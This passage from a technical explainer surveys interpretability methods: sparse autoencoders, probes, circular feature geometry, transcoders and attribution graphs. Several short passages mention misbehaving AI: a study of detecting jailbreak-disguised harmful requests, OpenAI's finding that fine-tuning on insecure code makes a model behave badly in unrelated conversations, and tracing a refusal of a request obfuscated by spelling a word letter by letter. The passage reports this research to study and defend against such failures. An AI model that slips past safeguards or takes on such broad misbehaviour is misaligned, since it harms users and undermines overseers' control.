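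Feature absorption is a worse problem. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" by two directions of length 1 at right angles, and texts about dogs always activate both. An accurate dictionary uses two latents for a dog and incurs a penalty of 2λ. Another dictionary could give its dog latent the sum of the two directions, which has length 1.41, and make its animal latent respond to every animal except dogs. This misleading dictionary rebuilds every vector equally well but uses only one latent for a dog, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ and gives it a lower training loss.

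A researcher who looks at this animal latent will see cats, horses and foxes, label it "animal", and not notice that dogs are missing. David Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in real dictionaries in 2024 by studying the first letters of words. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S but was inactive on "short", because a latent for "short" had absorbed the information. They could identify the error because it is easy to check which words start with S, but there is no complete list of examples to check a latent against for a concept like deception.

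Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In chanind-goodfire's version, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 8,192 and the full 32,768. If "animal" is in the first group and "dog" is in a later one, the first group has to represent dogs without the dog latent, so the animal latent must respond to them. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, this training finds more useful concepts and resolves flaws in earlier SAEs, but the technical paper for the same release lists whether it solves feature splitting as an open question.

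The same arithmetic causes trouble for compositional codes, such as the earlier one that built a hundred coloured objects from 20 directions. A dictionary with room for a hundred latents could use one for each combination, so fewer latents would be active and the penalty would be lower. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs learn such false compounds in toy models and ask whether this also happens in language models. If so, a larger dictionary could hide the reusable parts that the model computes with.

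### No canonical set of units

SAEs that differ only in their random starting values can learn different latents, which is evidence against treating latents as the model's own units. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained such SAEs, each with 131,000 latents, on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared. Klindt and colleagues suggest that imperfect encoders and optimisation may explain such differences, since sparse coding theory predicts a unique solution under ideal conditions.

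Bricken and colleagues had reported more agreement. They compared dictionaries from two one-layer transformers trained with different random seeds and matched each latent to the one with the most similar activations in the other dictionary. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This test is more lenient because several latents can share the same best match, and latents with a correlation of 0.72 still differ substantially. The small model may also have had fewer features for a dictionary to learn. Both results are compatible with a core of common features that reappear reliably and a large number of others that depend on chance. The neuron-like latents that Shabalin and Piotrowski found to survive retraining seem to belong to that core.

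Average scores do not show this instability. Two of chanind-goodfire's runs with identical settings differed by only about 0.0001 in the fraction of variance explained. Reconstruction error would give no basis for choosing between two such dictionaries, even if many of their latents did not match.

Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues examined the choice of dictionary size in their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some reduced the reconstruction error, which showed that the smaller dictionary had missed them. Others were finer versions of latents it already had. They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries were therefore incomplete,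 and latents in large ones could be divided further.

Latents depend on the dictionary's seed and size, so counting them is not a way to count a model's concepts. They can still be useful, just as city maps and street maps are both useful, but an explanation should specify which dictionary it uses and, ideally, hold across different seeds and sizes.

### A simple probe did better

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. If latents correspond to real concepts, a detector that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples, so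 it should work better on the new jailbreaks.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe trained directly on the activations did better, and was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. Detectors that used a single latent could not fit even the training examples. Detectors that combined about 20 latents could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. A linear probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The SAE had therefore discarded some of the relevant information, so a better choice of latents could not have closed the whole gap.

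*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found much the same on 113 classification datasets, which is stronger evidence than one task on one family of models. The researchers deliberately chose conditions in which SAEs might help, such as very few examples, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. SAEs did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline. They also concluded that lower reconstruction error had not led to better probes.

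A later experiment by chanind-goodfire supports that last point. On the same 113 tasks, detectors using one to five latents scored between 0.77 and 0.79 AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, while a probe on the raw activations scored 0.93. Some gap is expected because the raw probe can use all 2,304 numbers. More tellingly, a sixteenfold increase in dictionary size, from 32,768 to 524,288 latents, brought no measurable gain.

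Smith and colleagues announced that they would give basic SAE research a lower priority for now. Their result shows that someone who already has labelled examples of a concept can detect it more accurately and with less compute by using a probe, but it does not show that the latents they studied were meaningless.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

A linear probe finds only the concept its labelled examples describe, while an SAE needs no labels. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng and colleagues used this distinction to reply to the negative results, arguing that most came from tasks in which researchers already knew what they were looking for. Bricken and colleagues' latent for encoded text fits this argument, since nobody would have collected labelled examples of it beforehand.

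In 2025, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to study why fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared latent activations before and after such training and looked for those that had increased. The latent that stood out responded to morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up in the original model produced similar misbehaviour, and turning it down in the fine-tuned model reduced the misbehaviour. The researchers got the hypothesis for these tests from the autoencoder. A probe could have detected this feature, but only once someone suspected it was there.

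The Qwen Team similarly used SAEs to diagnose a common fault, mixing languages in an answer. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by activation and identified one for Chinese text, and suppressing it restored an English answer. They then added a fine-tuning loss that reduces the activation of such latents. To address endless repetition, they amplified the relevant latents to generate repetitive examples, which reinforcement learning could then teach the model to avoid. These uses require only a latent that matches the problem closely enough, not a complete or unique dictionary.

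Evidence for steering (changing a model's behaviour through its latents) is more mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites earlier work in which removing latents stopped a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) more effectively than the alternatives when labelled data were scarce. It also cites a study that used latents to remove a bias from a classifier, but notes that each of these papers examines a single example, with baselines of varying strength. In *AxBench*, Stanford researchers found that even simple methods beat SAEs at steering. SAEs seem to have the same weakness in steering as in detection when the desired behaviour is known in advance.

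Google DeepMind has acted on a similar view. Nine months after publishing its negative result, it released Gemma Scope 2, although *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says basic research on SAEs remains a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues are now less interested in new SAE designs than in using existing ones to investigate strange behaviour and trace circuits. The problems they suggest include measuring how much an SAE misses and how much that matters. This affects searches for unknown features, because they cannot find a feature that has no latent.

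## Concepts that a single direction cannot represent

A sparse autoencoder gives each latent one direction, which suits a property such as "mentions Paris" that can be absent, weak or strong. But the days of the week run in a loop, and positions along a single line cannot reproduce which days are neighbours.

### Days of the week on a circle

GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in calendar order around a circle, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. If α counts the days from Monday (0) to Sunday (6), the idealised coordinates are

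(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

| Day | Coordinates | Distance from Monday on the circle | Distance with seven separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.95 | 1.41 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1.95 | 1.41 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.87 | 1.41 |

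In the last column, each day has its own direction at right angles to the others, so every pair of days is equally far apart and the order is lost. The circle keeps the order, but neither coordinate is enough alone. For example, the first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The rule that "A and B" is the sum of A and B also fails, because Monday plus Wednesday is (0.78, 0.97), which points in exactly the same direction as Tuesday.

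Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into simpler parts. The parts could be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, like separate directions for dog breeds. The weekday circle is irreducible because the value of one coordinate limits the possible values of the other, and both are usually active.

The researchers searched for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and scoring each group's reconstructions for irreducibility. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The researchers did not know why so few of the other high-scoring groups were interpretable.

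They then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. At the weekday's token, the researchers replaced the circle coordinates with those of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

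### August plus six is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes how Llama 3.1 8B calculates with months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Goodfire researchers found this mechanism while looking for one that would rotate the circle, for example by two sevenths of a turn to add two days.

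The model represents these numbers on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had already reported a separate circle for each decimal digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), combined circles with a straight line into a helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through the sum 6 + 8:

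- On the circle of 2, 0 + 0 = 0.
- On the circle of 5, 1 + 3 = 4.
- On the circle of 10, 6 + 8 = 14, which is at position 4.

These positions fit 4, 14 and 24 equally well, but the circle of 20 separates 14 from the other two.

Feucht and colleagues located a small subspace at layer 18 that holds the sum, then copied its contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time across months, weekdays and hours. Copying from a months question into an addition prompt never gave a month, and gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. When the model got a months question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. Many of these errors therefore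 arose when the model converted the sum to a month.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP block, do the adding, and they form clusters that each handle one circle. However, to change the answer by moving the sum around these circles, the researchers had to enlarge them to ten times their natural size, so later layers probably also use information that the circles do not contain.

Engels and colleagues showed that models read the starting day from the weekday circle. But at the last token, where Llama 3.1 8B does the addition, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25, several layers after the sum had appeared. The model uses the weekday circle for input and output, and does the arithmetic on other circles.

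### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, an intervention that moves in a straight line can leave the region the model normally uses. On the idealised circle, with a radius of 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, where all seven days are about equally close.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points in turn, along either the curve or the straight line. Along the curve, probability moved from each day to the next in order, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days. Goodfire's *Steering Along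 Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* adds that, on the straight line, some probability went to words that are not days.

The researchers also measured how well distances between activations matched distances between the model's output probabilities.

| Concept | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
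| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

When they instead searched for activations that would produce natural outputs, they arrived at the same curve. They found similar results in a video model that predicts the position of a car on a hill. This method needs labelled examples to place the averages, but *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes learning the curved surface from unlabelled data.

A curve through the averages for the seven days does not show that the points between them have any meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering at layer 2, so that most of the model still processed the changed activation. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as expected of seven separate states. The transitions at layer 28 may be smooth only because that layer is close to the output.

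Gupta and colleagues also looked for concepts that might lie in the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation toward Sunday, which suggested that the circle encodes continuous time. Gupta and colleagues saw the same movement, but explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. "Very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along a separate, straight "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours.

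When a prompt divided a flight between two days, activations moved toward the centre but stayed lined up with one of the days, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. Weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour or temperature might behave differently. Part of the seven-step pattern also came from the logits of the weekday names.

### How a dictionary tiles a curve

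A dictionary could represent the weekday circle with four latents pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), two per axis because latent activations cannot be negative. Tuesday would activate two of them, at 0.62 and 0.78, for a total of 1.40. With one latent per day, the total is always 1. Averaged over the week, the sparsity penalty is about 27% higher with four latents, so training favours seven if the dictionary has room.

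A continuous concept can use up many latents. A dictionary needs 32 latents to cover every point on a circle with a squared error below 1% if only one latent is active at a time. A sphere would need at least about 400. Each latent might look like a separate concept, although together they describe only one.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a concept that forms a curve. In compact capture, a few latents act as shared coordinates for the whole curve. In shattering, each piece of the curve has its own latents. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping pieces. The researchers produced all three in artificial data by changing the number of active latents.

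They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and examined those that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, these SAEs needed far more latents than a curve has dimensions, which is a clear case of dilution. When the concept was the year, most SAEs had some latents that were active for every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives temperature as another example, with one latent for cold weather and its effects and another for extreme heat.

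Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different latents, since each SAE can divide the same curve at different places. This is plausible for curved concepts, but they argue from geometry and do not measure how much of the disagreement between SAEs tiling explains.

### Relations between features

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that a model's units encode how features combine as well as which features are present. For example, "surprise" produces joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". A plain sum of directions has no term for this difference.

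Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its latents. One part of this network adds up the latents with new weights. The other adds up products of pairs,

Σ vᵢvⱼfᵢfⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of latents, f is a latent's activation and v is a learned vector whose entries are multiplied one by one. A pair contributes only if both latents are active.

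The second network reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but the new weighted sum supplied 95.5% of the correction and the products only 4.5%. Training both networks together reduced the error by 41%. It also reduced the divergence from the model's original next-token probabilities by 50.9% with the weighted sum alone and 51.9% with the products included. Most of this improvement is weak evidence for a separate code for relations, because it comes from a weighted sum of latents, which an SAE's decoder already computes. Claflin accepts that much larger SAEs might learn some of these combinations.

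More direct evidence comes from changing one unit of the product network, which affected formal and emotional words in a way that the two properties could not explain separately (p = 0.027). But Claflin had picked this unit from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the same two properties, and all the training used only 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what the Qwen Team used. A simpler possibility is that the model computes joy from "surprise" and "birthday" and then stores it as an ordinary direction, in which case the SAE would need only one more latent.

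### Features that change over a sequence

The SAE loss treats each token's vector separately, even though neighbouring tokens usually share a topic and a tone. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of preceding text using about 33,000 web excerpts that ended with a day of the week. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the radius of the circle formed by the seven days. They then replaced the final word with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. The earlier text had mostly shifted the whole circle without rotating it. An analysis that ignored context could mistake this shift for a change of day.

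Lubana and colleagues introduced temporal feature analysis, a method for separating the two, in *Priors in Time*, which Goodfire lists among its November 2025 studies. The method splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. In the weekday excerpts, much of the shared shift should belong to the predictable part and the day to the new part.

Some geometry forms only as the model processes its input. In some of Wurgaft and colleagues' tasks, the prompt defines a graph of related items, and the model's activations take on the graph's shape. Engels and colleagues cite a small transformer whose activations form a fractal that represents the probabilities of possible next tokens. A dictionary with one fixed label per latent would describe both cases poorly, because the meaning of a position in activation space depends on the sequence.

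### Three remedies

Researchers can group the latents of an existing SAE. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed on colours, days and temperature, because latents for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Grouping latents that are active together worked better. Bhalla and colleagues did this by fitting an Ising model, in which a positive coupling means that two latents tend to be active together, and a negative one that they tend not to be, after accounting for all the other latents. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But the comparison of grouping methods used only three latents per concept, and the researchers call their approach a workaround because latents with mixed roles blur the groups.

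A second option is to fit a subspace or curve to one known concept, as the steering and addition studies did. This would take little compute even for Kimi K2, since it needs only a modest set of prompts, but it cannot find a concept that nobody has thought of.

The third is a dictionary whose basic units are small subspaces. If a unit has two directions and the penalty applies to their combined length, every weekday costs

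√(cos² + sin²) = 1

which is the same as having its own latent, so training has no reason to cut up the circle. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, in *Projecting Assumptions*, support this approach with artificial data, in which SAEs missed concepts whose geometry did not fit the SAE's design. Matryoshka SAEs also have built-in structure, but for hierarchies, and Bhalla and colleagues' tests included them.

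| Remedy | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Group existing latents | Statistics for up to 537 million pairs with 32,768 latents, or 500 billion with a million | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Fit a known concept | Labelled prompts for each concept | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Use subspaces as units | A new dictionary for each layer, with the size of the subspaces chosen in advance | Vision models, by Goodfire in July 2026 |

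### Where straight lines are enough

The weekday circle contradicts the assumption that each concept needs only one direction, but ordinary linear probes can still read it. The circle lies in a flat plane, so two probes are enough, one for each coordinate. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense. Feucht and colleagues also used linear probes to find the number circles.

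A straight line stays close to a curve over short distances. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre of a circle of radius 1, so a small adjustment barely leaves the circle. In the time-of-day experiment, the straight direction changed the model's prediction, while the circle did not. If weekdays are really seven states, seven latents describe them well, although they leave out the order of the days.

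A curve also has more freedom to fit the data, so it is easier to find one that fits but that the model does not use, and causal tests become harder. A straight line is therefore a sensible first attempt. For larger changes, researchers should compare it with a curve wherever they have labelled examples, because even when a concept such as age looks simple, straight-line distances between its values may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

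## Tracing how features compute an output

A dictionary of features can show that a model represents Dallas in one layer and Texas in a later one, but not whether the first led to the second. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained that the MLP blocks between the layers make this hard to trace because a typical sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect of a Dallas feature on a Texas feature then depends on the state of all those neurons, and a circuit that includes them all is too large to understand.

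### Replacing the MLP blocks

Their answer was the transcoder, a sparse replacement for an MLP block. If x is the vector entering the block and y is the block's output, a transcoder computes

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec f

Training reduces the squared difference between y and ŷ while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each latent has an encoder vector e, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream. Since the residual stream is a sum, a latent with activation a and decoder vector d directly contributes a × (d · e) to a later latent with encoder vector e, a calculation that involves no neurons.

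Chains of transcoders can still be long, because models often strengthen the same feature over several layers. With one transcoder per layer, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path of length seven that consisted entirely of Copenhagen latents for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". They therefore developed the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

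ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) f_k

where the sum runs over all layers k up to and including ℓ. The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty,

λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ fᵢ)

where dᵢ is all of latent i's decoder vectors joined end to end. The tanh function levels off, so a very strong activation costs little more than a fairly strong one.

If three successive layers add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the Texas direction to the residual stream, separate transcoders need three active latents, with decoder lengths that add up to 1. A CLT needs only one, and its joined decoder vector has length √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) ≈ 0.62, so the penalty is also lower. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT replaced the chain with latents at layer 1, and the average path through the graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

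### From latents to a graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the original model, and save the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the activations of the latents.
2. Replace each MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction, then add the reconstruction error back as a separate term.
3. Hold the saved attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, so that information flows linearly from one latent to the next.
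4. Calculate how much each latent, input token and error term contributes to each later latent and to the output.
5. Remove the parts with little influence on the output.

The second step ensures that this local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the match is guaranteed by construction, it isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

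The weight of the edge from latent s to latent t is

a_s × Σ d_(s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

where the sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads. J_ℓ is the linear map that carries a vector from layer ℓ to the place where t reads it, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a Texas latent at the token "Dallas" has activation 2 and writes vectors that add up to (0.3, 0.4). A later "say Austin" latent, at the last token, has encoder vector (1, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.5. If one head carries the vector across with an attention weight of 0.6 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, the edge weight is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. If a "say a capital" latent contributes 0.7 and an error term contributes −0.1, the total is 1.2. This total is the "say Austin" latent's activation, provided it exceeds the latent's threshold.

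The pruning algorithm first converts edge weights into shares of influence. In this example, the absolute values of the edges into "say Austin" add up to 1.4, so Texas supplies 43% of the influence on it, the capital latent 50% and the error 7%. If "say Austin" supplies 40% of the influence on the output, Texas supplies 17% by this route (43% × 40%). The algorithm adds up these products over every route and, by default, keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Researchers then read the remaining latents and manually group those with similar roles.

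Error terms are nodes with no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there. Two scores measure how much this matters. Completeness is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from errors, with more weight given to important nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without meeting an error. Small losses compound along a path. If errors supply 10% of the influence at every step, only 59% of it is free of errors after five steps.

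Computing the full graph takes roughly one backward pass through the model for each active latent. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, had 235 active latents per token on average, so a 1,000-token prompt would need about 235,000 passes. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues instead start at the output and expand only the most influential nodes.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

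In the companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, which combined with "say a capital" latents to activate "say Austin". In the other, the influence of "Dallas" bypassed Texas through a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

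To test the graph, the researchers changed activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. The researchers then traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" latents. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

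The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because the prompt still mentions Dallas and a model that relied only on the shortcut would still say "Austin". The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects. However, they suppressed groups by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which pushes the model outside its usual range. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention. Some of the reported effects on other latents agree with the graph automatically, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. The researchers therefore consider changes in the model's actual output the most important evidence.

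Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode later applied the same method to open models. In their account, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B also activates "Texas" and then "say Austin", alongside a direct route from Dallas. Together with the neuron circuit for Dallas described earlier, this result makes the intermediate "Texas" step one of the better-supported findings about how language models reason.

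Tracing can also reveal mechanisms that researchers did not expect. Haiku continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph linked the last word to "rabbit" and "habit" latents that were active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had guessed that Haiku would choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. Changing the latents changed that word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found such latents in about half of the poems they examined.

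### Half the tokens and a quarter of the prompts

A stricter test leaves out the error terms and runs the model on the CLT's reconstructions alone. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model and a CLT of 10 million latents. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with no more than 80% confidence, and the most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. This figure applies only to the research model. Haiku's CLT, with 30 million latents, had a larger reconstruction error (21.7%, against 11.5%).

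They also compared the local replacement model with the original after changing the same activation in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew in later layers, and larger dictionaries did worse at predicting the size of the effects. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

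Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging a tool they had built, and the cases they published come from the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does with the prompt.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an attempt to explain why Haiku refused a harmful request in which one word was spelled out letter by letter. The graph suggested that the refusal did not depend on the request's verb, and Haiku still refused when the researchers substituted a harmless one. This taught them something about Haiku's behaviour, but when they traced the refusal further back, they mostly found error nodes and could not explain it.

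A graph also leaves out inactive latents, even when their inactivity is the explanation. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are suppressed when it recognises a name. Explaining why it confidently invents a fact requires knowing why those latents are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin, but they had to know which prompts to compare.

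### One prompt at a time

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs execution traces, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the same first digit as the correct sum, 95, and the same last digit as 9 + 9. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that the last digit of 6 + 6 would predict.

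Many of the intermediate latents act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". The circles that other researchers found in models' representations of numbers do not appear. The joint account attributes their absence to the transcoders' training objective, which preserves information but not geometry, so transcoders can break up a curve as SAEs do.

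One can try to describe the model across all prompts by leaving out the activations. The dot product of one latent's combined decoder vectors with another's encoder vector does not depend on the prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight, V. With millions of latents, though, many pairs overlap by accident, including pairs that are never active together. The researchers reduce this interference by using

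V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is an average over a large sample of text. The result is zero for two latents that are never active together. It is also zero if one latent always prevents the other from becoming active, so the correction hides strong inhibition.

### More parameters than the model

A CLT needs a separate set of decoder vectors for every pair of an earlier and a later layer. For a model with 60 layers, 100,000 latents per layer and a residual stream of width 7,168, close to the shape of Kimi K2, the number of decoder parameters is

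(60 × 61 / 2) × 100,000 × 7,168 ≈ 1.3 trillion

which is more than Kimi K2 has in total. The last row of the table is based on a suggestion by Ameisen and colleagues: give each latent one decoder vector, and let all latents share one linear map for each pair of layers.

| Design | Encoder parameters | Decoder parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transcoder per layer | 43 billion | 43 billion | 86 billion |
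| Cross-layer transcoder | 43 billion | 1,312 billion | 1,355 billion |
| Cross-layer with shared maps | 43 billion | 134 billion | 177 billion |

Doubling the number of layers would double the sizes in the first row but quadruple the decoder size in the second. The shared maps would remove most of that extra size, but Ameisen and colleagues only suspect that the maps would keep most of the benefit.

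Computing time is a smaller obstacle than these totals suggest. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 GPU, using 3 billion tokens. Scaling that estimate by the number of parameters gives about 14,000 hours for the example's 6 million latents, or about a week on ten nodes of eight GPUs. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the parameters alone fill 2.7 TB at two bytes each. Training also needs the input and output of every MLP block, which would take up about 5,000 TB for 3 billion tokens.

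*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that addresses several of these problems. The library divides the latents among GPUs so that none has to hold the whole transcoder, and it compresses stored activations. For Llama 3.2 1B, compression cut about 20 TB to around 4 TB, although rounding to 8 bits introduces an error of 12.5%. Once few enough latents are active, the library looks up only their decoder vectors instead of multiplying by the whole decoder matrix. Training with 65,536 latents in each of the 16 layers took 17 hours on eight H100s. By the formula above, that CLT has about 20 billion parameters, many times more than the model it explains.

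Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, changed how a CLT chooses its active latents. Ordinary TopK keeps the same number in every layer, but a model's middle layers are much harder to reconstruct. Their method ranks the latents of all layers together by score and keeps the top 360 for each token, an average of ten per layer in Qwen3 8B. A latent's score is its activation multiplied by the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors.

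| Method | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance | Dead latents | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

The gain over ordinary TopK is small in variance and more noticeable in the replacement score. Because the number of active latents is fixed, the researchers could also use sparse lookups from the start, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast on 128 GPUs. They avoided storing activations by running the model during training and keeping only a small buffer.

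None of this reduces the number of decoder parameters, which Zhuo and colleagues say kept them from going larger. In their experiments, doubling the number of latents lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the variance would take about 76 times as many latents.

Per-layer transcoders may therefore be the more realistic choice for a very deep model. In the joint replication, CLTs generally did better even with the same number of parameters, but Lindsey and colleagues describe the per-layer versions as not dramatically worse. In a mixture-of-experts model, either kind could replace a whole layer of experts together with its router, but the graph would then not show which experts ran or why.

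### A reward for skipping steps

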